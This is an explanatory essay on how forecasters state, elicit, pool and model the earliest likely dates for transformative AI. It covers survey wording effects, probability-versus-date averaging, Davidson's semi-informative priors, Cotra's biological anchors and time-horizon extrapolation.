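# How forecasters state and revise the earliest likely dates for transformative AI

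## What does a lower bound on the time to transformative AI mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, for instance by doubling the rate at which technology advances. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, so forecasters rarely name a single year. They spread probability over a range of years, and the early end of that range is a rough lower bound on the time left. Governments and laboratories can use this bound to judge how soon their safeguards may need to be ready.

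By a "lower bound" on the time to transformative AI, forecasters usually mean a 10% date, the date by which they see a 10% chance that it will have arrived, and so a 90% chance that it comes later or never. This is weaker than a lower bound in mathematics, which nothing can lie below. Arrival before the 10% date would surprise the forecaster but wouldn't refute the forecast.

### What has to arrive

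An earliest date for transformative AI is meaningless unless the forecaster says what must happen by then, and published definitions differ. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra required an impact at least as big as the Industrial Revolution's in her 2020 report, which estimated the computing power needed to train something like a human brain. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), meant AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", which he then narrowed to systems that can automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), draws the line at civilisational change and gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that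 has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

Those conditions could come years apart. A system might be able to take over long before it has put half the population out of work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, therefore separates three stages: what AI can do, how widely people deploy it, and how far society changes as a result. The study's own target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), belongs to the first stage and means systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains.

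Forecast dates can vary widely depending on the milestone. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, but anyone who quoted "the experts' date" without naming the milestone could be off by decades.

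The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI, mostly avoids the word AGI and uses narrower milestones:

- **Automated Coder (AC)**: the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts it.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)**: roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. The wording is that of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.
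- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)**: AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

All three describe capability, and none requires the economy to have changed. A date for TED-AI is therefore not a date for transformative AI in Cotra's sense, though many readers treat it as one. Even one forecaster's dates differ by milestone. Around the turn of 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median of mid-2032 for AC and January 2035 for TED-AI.

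Any definition of transformative AI leaves some vagueness about when it arrives. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers below can plan sensibly for it, yet disagree about the minute they walked into it. This hardly matters for a forecast of 2060, but when the early date is only a year or two away, people could disagree for that long about whether AI has already crossed the threshold.

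### Reading a distribution

A forecaster's cumulative distribution, F(t), is the probability they assign to transformative AI arriving on or before the date t. It starts near zero and rises over time, but may level off below 1 if the forecaster thinks transformative AI might never arrive. A quantile is the date at which F(t) reaches a given probability, such as 0.1 for the 10% date or 0.5 for the median. The mode is the most likely year of arrival, which is the year in which F(t) rises most.

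Ord works through Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI as it stood in early 2026. Kokotajlo is a good test case because people think of him as a leading proponent of short timelines. His 10% date was 2027, his mode 2028, his median 2030, and his 90% date was after 2050. Ord also splits the probability by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later still.

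| Date | Chance that TED-AI has arrived by then |
|---|---|
| During 2027 | 10% |
| January 2029 | 28% |
| End of 2030 | 50% |
| January 2033 | 63% |
| January 2037 | 76% |
| Some time after 2050 | 90% |

The 2027 figure means that Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance to a later arrival or none. The mode, 2028, is the best guess if someone insists on a single year, but he saw only a 27% chance of arrival by then and gave 2028 itself less than a fifth of the probability. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) puts the median, which splits the outcomes evenly, at December 2030. One outcome in ten lay beyond the 90% date, a quarter of a century or more away.

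The curve is therefore lopsided, taking about three and a half years to get from 10% to 50% and at least twenty more to reach 90%. Part of the reason is that arrival cannot happen in the past, which leaves little room for error on the early side, while delays have no such limit. The rest is ignorance about what happens if current methods fall short. Kokotajlo named two limitations he considered plausible obstacles: learning continually on the job, and learning from as little data as people do. He thought human-level performance on both might be only a few years away, but he also would not have been very surprised if progress so far covered only a small fraction of the distance. If it does, researchers need methods that nobody has yet found, and a forecaster has little basis for preferring 2040 to 2055, so the probability is spread thinly over many years.

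Lifland's preferred computer model gave a 90% chance of AC by 2062. His all-things-considered forecast, his final view after adjusting for what the model leaves out, gave a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. He adjusted mainly for possible mistakes in the model that he had not found and for data shortages that it does not represent.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The table therefore no longer reflects Kokotajlo's view, but it still shows how to read such a forecast.

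### Four numbers that pass for an early date

A strict lower bound is a date before which the forecaster holds arrival to be impossible, or so unlikely that plans can ignore it. Few forecasts that sound dismissive set such a bound. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls the company's prediction very unlikely to come true, but puts powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. Karnofsky wrote that the record of steady economic growth made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier, but in the same piece gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036. Both positions are coherent, since an event can be unlikely without being negligible, and most disaster planning is for events of that kind. At the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" within the following year, so any strict lower bound of his would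 have fallen almost on the day he wrote.

A 10% date is a much weaker claim than a strict lower bound, because it leaves a 10% chance of earlier arrival. The choice of 10% is also a convention, and someone who cares about 5% or 20% can ask for those dates. On a curve like Kokotajlo's, the 20% date is at most a year or so later than the 10% date.

The cumulative probability by the most likely year, or mode, is not fixed but depends on the shape of the forecaster's distribution. In a distribution with a long late tail, the mode comes before the median, which makes it sound early. Kokotajlo's cumulative probability by his most likely year was 27%. A forecaster with a flatter curve could name the same year as the mode with a cumulative probability of 12%.

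A date can also come from the year in which a scenario is set. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI agents that write code speeding up AI research during 2027, with superintelligence following by early 2028. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when drafting began and 2028 by publication, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post, suggests treating the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four futures in five would unfold more slowly. A scenario needs specific dates to have a plot, but many newspapers reported this one as a precise prediction.

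Ord argues from cases like this that any single number misstates a broad distribution. A listener who hears "four years", the gap between early 2026 and Kokotajlo's median, will take it to mean between three and five. They will not suspect a 10% chance of arrival within one year and another 10% chance that it takes more than 25. Ord thinks a clever policymaker who saw the whole curve would conclude that the forecaster has no idea, and that arrival could be next year or six presidential terms away. He grants that this conclusion understates the information in the curve, but thinks it is better than "four years".

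Ord also suspects that some people who seem to disagree about timelines hold compatible views. Some say that the world could change completely within a few years, while others say that ten or twenty years is more likely than a few. Both claims are true under Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. This can explain only part of the disagreement, because forecasters also differ when they report the same quantile, whether the median or the 10% date. But it is a good reason to publish three quantiles, as Lifland does with his 10%, 50% and 90% dates.

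### Time left, and conditions

A forecast stated as a calendar date covers a shorter period as time passes. Karnofsky's 2021 forecast of "more than 10% by 2036" covered the next fifteen years, but by late 2026 the same date was less than ten years away. A forecaster who instead keeps saying "ten years" is moving the date one year later every year. Any quoted bound therefore needs to include the date on which the forecaster gave it.

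Waiting also pushes a forecast's dates later. Suppose January 2029 comes, TED-AI has not arrived, and Kokotajlo has no other reason to revise his early-2026 curve. The 28% probability he had placed on earlier dates falls to zero, and the remaining 72% is scaled up to 100%. The new median is the date when the old curve reached 64%, just after January 2033, and the new 10% date is when it reached about 35%, later in 2029. Both dates are now later, although he has learned only that the event has not happened yet. Updating this way keeps the 10% date in the future until the milestone arrives, which can look like evasion but follows from the arithmetic.

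Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning that they cover only the futures in which some condition holds. Lifland and colleagues, for example, expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To turn this into an unconditional forecast, a reader also needs the chance of a slowdown and the chance of arrival despite one. In a made-up case, if the chance of arrival by some date is 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, then the unconditional chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Quoting the 50% as an unconditional forecast assumes that governments and companies will not substantially slow development on purpose.

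The difference between the two conditional figures does not measure how much a slowdown would delay transformative AI, either. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* raises this problem for conditional forecasts generally. People ask what will happen if a party wins an election when they want to know what its victory would cause. Governments might slow AI down because transformative AI was visibly close. In that case, the futures with a slowdown would be the ones in which it was nearest to begin with, and the difference between the figures would understate the delay.

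### Why preparation calls for the early end

If safeguards need to be ready before transformative AI arrives, planning to finish them on the median date leaves a 50% chance of being late. Planning to finish on the 10% date cuts that to 10%. The start date also has to allow for how long the work takes. Under Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, a five-year programme begun in January 2026 would have had about an even chance of finishing in time.

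Which quantile to aim for depends on how bad it is to be ready too late compared with too early. Suppose each year of lateness causes a loss of *a* and each year of being ready too soon causes a loss of *b*. Expected loss is lowest at the date t where F(t), the probability that transformative AI has arrived by t, equals *b* / (*a* + *b*). If the two losses are equal, that date is the median. If a year of lateness is nine times as bad, it is the 10% date. Real losses are less simple, and if a late safeguard is worthless, as it might be against a system that has already taken control, the target date is earlier still. Sarma and colleagues make the point in practical terms by comparing it to defence planning, where governments prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing that one is likely.

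The formula also shows when the early end of a forecast should not dominate a decision. Ord considers writing a book, which would take about five years to have its effect. He sees a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise expect and may still be the best use of his time. If AI does come first, he will have wasted some effort. In another of his examples, a mayor hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and there the same probability is a reason to act at once.

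## How are early dates elicited from people and combined?

The simplest way to get a 10% date is to ask someone for it. Surveys, expert panels and forecasting websites collect these estimates from hundreds or thousands of people and merge them into one curve. The early end of that curve depends not only on what the respondents believe but also on how the question was worded, who chose to reply and how the answers were merged. In one large survey of AI researchers, a change of wording moved the typical 10% date from five years away to ten years away.

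### Two ways to ask

A forecaster's curve links dates to probabilities, so a researcher can give a probability and ask for a date (the fixed-probability version) or give a date and ask for a probability (the fixed-year version). Either version should recover the same curve. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that used both. The survey asked some respondents "How many years from now will HLMI exist with 10% probability?" and asked others how likely HLMI was within a set number of years.

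AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has used both versions since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues, drawing on two venues in the first two waves and six from 2023. It asks about HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and about the full automation of labour, which is defined by occupations. Labour is fully automatable when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption.

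| Wave | Respondents | HLMI, 10% date | HLMI, 50% date | All occupations, 10% date | All occupations, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | – | 2059 | – | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 |

The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the occupation dates as 20 and 122 years away, which the table converts to calendar years. The 2023 dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. AI Impacts published the fourth wave only in September 2026, and that wave's 50% dates come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A dash means that these sources don't give a 10%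 date. The 2042 median is best quoted with its survey date, because respondents gave it in December 2024, before almost two years of further progress in AI.

Between 2016 and 2023, the median date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but the 10% date moved two years later. For all occupations, the median moved 22 years earlier and the 10% date one year later. The 10% dates moved later partly because seven years had passed without either milestone being reached. The time left until the 10% date still shrank, from nine years to about four for HLMI. A median that moves earlier is therefore poor evidence about the 10% date, even within a single series of surveys.

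### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts assigns each respondent to one version at random and keeps them on it throughout. A large difference between the versions therefore comes from the question, since the two groups of people should be alike. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers from the 2023 wave, before any curve-fitting. The median answers give these early dates:

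| Milestone | Asked for the date with a 10% chance | Asked for the chance by a set date |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 5 years | 10% within 10 years |
| Every occupation | 40 years | 10% within 50 years |

The typical respondent's 10% date for HLMI was 2028 under one wording and 2033 under the other. The medians were further apart, at 20 and 40 years. The same pattern appears for single jobs. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked for the date by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. Fixing the year makes people forecast later arrival across the survey's milestones.

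A likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to keep a judgement close to a number one has already seen. Respondents asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years may take those years as a hint about the sensible range and spread low, middling and high probabilities across it, whereas respondents who supply the dates themselves get no such hint. The survey can't prove this explanation, because the two versions differ both in the numbers they show and in whether they ask for probabilities or dates.

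The switch from tasks to occupations matters far more, and is harder to explain. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able, or nearly able, to do every job. Yet the 50% dates for the two were 69 years apart in 2023 and still 56 years apart in the fourth wave. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents expect people to have AI that does everything better than they can and then leave it unused for several generations. He suspects the respondents did not think the question through.

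The two sets of questions also differ in more than the definition. Before the HLMI question, respondents read an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about surgeons may give respondents a vivid sense of how hard the last few jobs will be, or they may feel obliged to give a later date than the one they gave for surgeons. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors still do not know why the gap is so large.

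The median respondent's early date for roughly the same achievement therefore ranges from 2028 to 2073, depending on which of four questions was asked. Readers seldom see this range. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### From three points to a curve

Each respondent gives three points, such as the dates for 10%, 50% and 90% probability. To compare people who answered different versions of the question, analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's three points, which estimates the probability that person would give for any year. AI Impacts used a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail toward later dates. Two numbers determine its shape and scale.

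The fitting procedure picks the two numbers that minimise the squared error

Σ (*pᵢ* − *F*(*tᵢ*))²

where *pᵢ* is the respondent's probability for the date *tᵢ* and *F*(*tᵢ*) is the fitted curve's probability for that date. With two numbers to adjust and three points to hit, the curve usually misses somewhere. Adamczewski found that in the bad cases it matched two points closely and all but ignored the third, and the neglected point was always the 10% or the 90% one. The early date is thus one of the two answers that the procedure is most likely to distort.

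The distortion can be large for an individual. In one of his examples, ranked at about the 84th percentile for poor fit, the odds at the respondent's 10% point were off by a factor of 13. Odds of one to nine, multiplied by 13, become a probability of about 59%; divided by 13, they become less than 1%. Squared error tolerates such misses because it treats a gap of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere, although moving from 1% to 6% is a much bigger change of belief than moving from 50% to 55%. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead,

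−Σ [*pᵢ* ln *F*(*tᵢ*) + (1 − *pᵢ*) ln(1 − *F*(*tᵢ*))]

which penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. The choice of curve matters to anyone reading one person's early date, but hardly affects the published one.

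### Why the pooling rule moves the early date

The rule for combining the curves has a much larger effect. For example, two forecasters might each describe the time remaining with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Their medians are 4 and 16 years, and both have a log standard deviation of 1. The 10% point of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations below its middle, so each forecaster's 10% date is the median multiplied by *e*^−1.28, or about 0.28. The early forecaster's 10% date is therefore 1.1 years away, and the late forecaster's is 4.4 years away.

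One way to pool them is to average the dates, which puts the joint 10% date at about 2.8 years. The alternative is to average the probabilities for each date and look for the date at which the average reaches 10%:

½ [Φ(ln(*t*/4)) + Φ(ln(*t*/16))] = 0.1

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The solution is about 1.65 years, more than a year sooner.

| | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
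|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 1.1 years | 4 years | 14 years |
| Late forecaster | 4.4 years | 16 years | 58 years |
| Average of the dates | 2.8 years | 10 years | 36 years |
| Average of the probabilities | 1.65 years | 8 years | 39 years |

The gap arises because the early forecaster supplies nearly all of the near-term probability. At 1.65 years she gives 18.8% and the late forecaster gives 1.2%, which average to 10%. He can lower that average only so far, because his probability can't fall below zero. When the two average their dates instead, each year he adds to his own date moves the result half a year later, without limit. This method puts the 10% date at 2.8 years, but by then the average of their probabilities has already reached 20%.

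Each rule rests on an assumption about why the forecasters disagree. Averaging probabilities is right if one of the two curves is correct and nobody can tell which, so each gets half the weight. The disagreement then counts as uncertainty, and the pooled curve is wider, relative to its median, than either forecaster's own. Averaging dates makes sense if both forecasters are estimating the same curve and their individual errors tend to cancel out. In this example, the result is another lognormal curve with the same log standard deviation of 1, so the disagreement adds no uncertainty.

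For AI timelines, the first assumption seems closer to the truth. The early and late camps disagree about whether current methods can produce transformative AI at all, and a date halfway between theirs may seem likely to neither camp.

In the survey's raw answers, the mean 10% date for full automation of labour was about 508,000 years away, because a few respondents typed enormous numbers, while the median was 40 years. AI Impacts averages probabilities instead, which keeps such answers from dominating the result but gives people with short timelines a strong influence on the early end. The published 10% date for HLMI, 2027, is earlier than the median respondent's under either wording. For all occupations, the published date is 2037, while the median respondent gave 2063 or 2073, depending on the wording. Someone who reads "researchers see a 10% chance by 2037" will probably mistake this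 for the typical researcher's view.

Taking the median of the probabilities at each date avoids this, and Adamczewski prefers it, though he rates his confidence that it is an improvement as very low. It also has the practical advantage that taking the median of the dates gives the same curve. But the median can entirely discard a minority's view, which is important information for someone preparing for an early arrival. If one respondent in five gives a 50% chance of arrival by some date and the other four give no chance, the average probability is 10% but the median is zero.

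Another rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, which responds more strongly to extreme views. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to about 3.2%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% to about 1.0%, whereas a plain average stays near 5%. The rule makes sense only if the person who gave 0.1% really meant 0.1%. It also fails when anyone enters exactly 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

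Adamczewski's own summary combines the task and occupation questions and uses the median. It reaches a 20% chance in 2048, whereas the original method reached 20% for HLMI in 2031. Both use the same survey data, so the 17-year difference comes from the analysis. He also shows the spread of opinion, which a single curve cannot represent. For 2048, the middle half of respondents ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance.

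### Panels and forecasting platforms

A one-off survey questions many people for about a quarter of an hour each. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, instead surveys the same panel every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel includes computer scientists, economists and technologists, whose answers the institute compares with the general public's. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions.

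In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI, which it defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

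These dates are conditional on arrival this century. If the chance of arrival is 80%, a 50% conditional chance by 2050 becomes an unconditional chance of about 40%. This figure is approximate because the median 80% and the median 2050 may come from different panellists. The early end shifts by fewer percentage points, since a 10% conditional chance becomes about 8%.

The question also asks about a future vote of the panel, which provides a judge for an event that has no official one. But the resulting date is when the panel agrees that the capability exists, which could come some time after the capability itself. An earlier question caused a related problem. The institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.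 But someone could be sure that the scenario will not happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to choose it. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, a critic welcomed the institute's decision to correct the wording.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, asks each participant for a full probability distribution, drawn as a curve over a range of possible dates. Participants can leave some probability beyond the end of the range and revise their curves whenever they like. The site averages everyone's latest curves, giving more weight to recent ones. Its pooled 10% date can therefore be read directly from the combined curve, without interpolating between three points. But because Metaculus averages probabilities, the early end of the curve leans towards the participants with the shortest timelines, as it does in the AI Impacts surveys. The weighting also lets the date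 move quickly after news, even if most participants have not returned to the question. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecast time remaining until AGI on Metaculus questions has fallen from about 50 years to five.

### Who chooses to answer

The people who reply to a survey may differ from those who ignore it. In 2023 about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. In the fourth wave it wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake.

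AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this has not distorted the results much. The invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which gives people worried about AI little extra reason to respond. About 95% of those who answer one question finish the survey. The project also looked up demographic details of people who had not replied. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to take part as the average, and those who did take part expected HLMI sooner. A sample that fully represented them would therefore give somewhat earlier dates.

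The strongest check for bias in the *FAQ* concerns estimates of risk rather than dates. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very capable AI gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similar disaster, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that people strongly worried about AI are not responsible for the 5% figure. It doesn't show that the sample's dates are unbiased, because researchers' interest in the subject could affect their timelines without affecting the median risk estimate.

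Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts invitation list probably underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws names. These researchers may well expect faster change. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading laboratories. The sample is small, so this finding is only suggestive, and it doesn't show which group is right. Laboratory staff see unpublished results, but they also have careers and money staked on rapid progress.

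According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the 170 respondents to a well-known survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and only 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019) reports that the AGI groups gave the shortest timelines in Müller and Bostrom's survey. People who choose to work on AGI presumably think it is achievable, so a sample drawn from their conferences is optimistic from the start.

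The dates people give depend on who is asked, even when the wording is identical. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

### Small probabilities

To give a 10% date, people have to judge a fairly unlikely event, and most have little practice at this. Many answer coarsely. When asked in 2023 for the chance that machines could do every occupation within ten years, at least half of the respondents wrote 0%. Few can have meant that it was strictly impossible, and some had probably rounded down from 1% or 2%. Such rounding is harmless in a median, but it removes the evidence needed to find a strict lower bound.

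People can also overstate small probabilities. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses the concern that someone who writes 5% may mean something closer to 0.01%, because 5% looks like a small number on a percentage scale. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a similar effect in a survey published in 2023, which asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of rare events for comparison. The percentage scale may have anchored people to large numbers and the examples to tiny ones, so neither figure clearly reflects what they believed.

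If people overstate small chances of early arrival in the same way, their 10% dates are too early, and if they round those chances down to zero, the dates are too late. Both errors should be worse for a 1% date than for a 10% date, because changing a question's format can shift stated probabilities near zero by orders of magnitude.

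## How do quantitative models produce an early date?

A quantitative model breaks one hard question, the chance of transformative AI by a given year, into several easier ones. A forecaster might estimate how fast some capability grows and how much of it the milestone requires. The model then combines these estimates into a probability distribution over arrival dates, which includes a 10% date. Forecasters therefore don't have to judge a small probability directly, which people do badly. But they still choose the inputs, and the early end of the distribution often depends on only one or two of them.

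### Counting failed attempts

The simplest of these models leaves out what AI systems can do. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has yet built AGI, which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

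He starts with the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially treats every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* failures in a row, the chance that the next trial also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance of failure was 65/66 for the next year, 66/67 for the year after, and so on. The first 16 of these fractions multiply to 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

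Davidson thinks 20% is too high, because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten. He therefore lets the forecaster set four inputs that Laplace's rule fixes:

- the chance of success on the first trial
- the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower that chance
- the date at which serious attempts began
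- what counts as one trial

If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Davidson prefers *v* = 1. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is then

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Setting this probability to 10% and solving for *m* puts the 10% date (*N* + *n* − 1)/9 years ahead. The table uses both formulas, counting from the end of 2020 with one trial per calendar year.

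| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | 10% date |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 2028 |
| 1/100 | 9% | 2039 |
| 1/300 | 4% | 2061 |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 2139 |

The last three rows cover the range Davidson favours, and their 10% dates span a century. He chose the range by comparing AGI with other achievements, such as 11 ambitious technologies that took scientists a median of 75 years to develop. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

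The definition of a trial also matters. Davidson tries defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in either the total work done by AI researchers or the computing power used for the largest systems. Both quantities were growing fast, so many more trials fit between 2020 and 2036. With central inputs, the chance by 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when he counts researchers' work and to 15% when he counts computing power.

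His final estimate gives a 30% starting weight to each definition and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. The model then shifts weight towards the versions that make 64 years of failure less surprising. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, or 1% and 18% with the low-end and high-end choices. The chance therefore reaches 10% after 2036 in the central case and before 2036 in the high-end case. In the low-end case it is still only 5% in 2100, so it reaches 10% later than that.

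The model is useful against the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed to build it for so long. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. Someone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mostly on a prior belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The model does not account for how close AI has come to AGI. In 2021, Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. But the model also leaves out AI's progress since then, so its results are at most a starting point for forecasters to adjust with other evidence.

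### Comparing the compute needed with the compute affordable

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimates when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. She measures training by compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed, and uses biology to guess how many operations would be enough.

Each guess at the compute required is a biological anchor. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. At about 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or roughly 30 years, that comes to 10^24 operations. The largest anchor is the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolutionary history, which Cotra estimated at about 10^41 operations. The anchors in between combine a network about as powerful as the brain with different guesses about how much experience it would need to learn from. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found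 them, which gave her a probability distribution over the compute required.

Then she projected what a developer could afford. Transformative AI becomes affordable by year *t* with probability

*F*(*t*) = P(*R* ≤ *S*(*t*) × *C*(*t*) × *A*(*t*))

where *R* is the compute required with 2020 methods, *S* is the money spent on the largest training run, *C* is the number of operations a dollar buys, and *A* is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the requirement since 2020. In her central case, the price of computation halved about every two and a half years and the requirement halved every two to three. Spending on the largest run reached $1 billion in 2025 and then doubled every two years until it approached 1% of the economy. These are inputs from 2020, and a forecaster using the method today would replace them. Together they made affordable compute, measured in 2020 terms, grow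 about tenfold every two and a half years.

As affordable compute rises, it reaches the anchors that require the least compute first. The 10% date therefore depends on how much weight those anchors have and how fast spending grows in the first decade or so. Whether evolution used 10^41 or 10^43 operations hardly affects the date.

Cotra estimated an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036 under her central assumptions, 2% under conservative ones and 45% under aggressive ones. The date by which she gave it a 10% chance was therefore before 2036 under the central and aggressive assumptions, and after 2036 under the conservative ones. The method assumes that developers lack only enough compute. If they also need data or ideas that arrive more slowly, its early dates are too early.

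### Extending a trend

The AI Futures Project's first models used neither past failures nor brains. They began with the time horizon, the length of task, measured in a skilled human's working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the time needed to get from a horizon of *H*₀ to one of *H* is

*D* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀)

where *D* is the doubling time. Suppose an AI system has a horizon of 16 hours, and automating AI research takes a horizon of one work-year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon must grow 125-fold, which is almost exactly seven doublings. They take 21 months at three months each, 28 months at four and 49 months at seven.

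The doublings may also speed up. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, *n* of them take

*D* × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1

If the first doubling takes four months, seven doublings now take about 21 months instead of 28. The total stays below 10*D*, or 40 months, for any number of doublings *n*, so the curve reaches every finite horizon within that time.

| Horizon required | 3 months per doubling | 4 months | 7 months | 4 months, each 10% shorter |
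|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month (160 hours) | 10 months | 13 months | 23 months | 12 months |
| 1 work-year | 21 months | 28 months | 49 months | 21 months |
| 10 work-years | 31 months | 41 months | 72 months | 26 months |
| 1,000 work-years | 51 months | 68 months | 119 months | 33 months |

If the target is low, the forecast date changes little when each doubling is assumed to take less time than the last. For a one-month horizon, this acceleration brings the date forward by about a month, while shortening the doubling time from seven months to three brings it forward by more than a year. For a target of 1,000 work-years, acceleration brings the date forward by almost three years. The earliest dates therefore come mainly from combining a low target with a short doubling time, and acceleration matters more for high targets.

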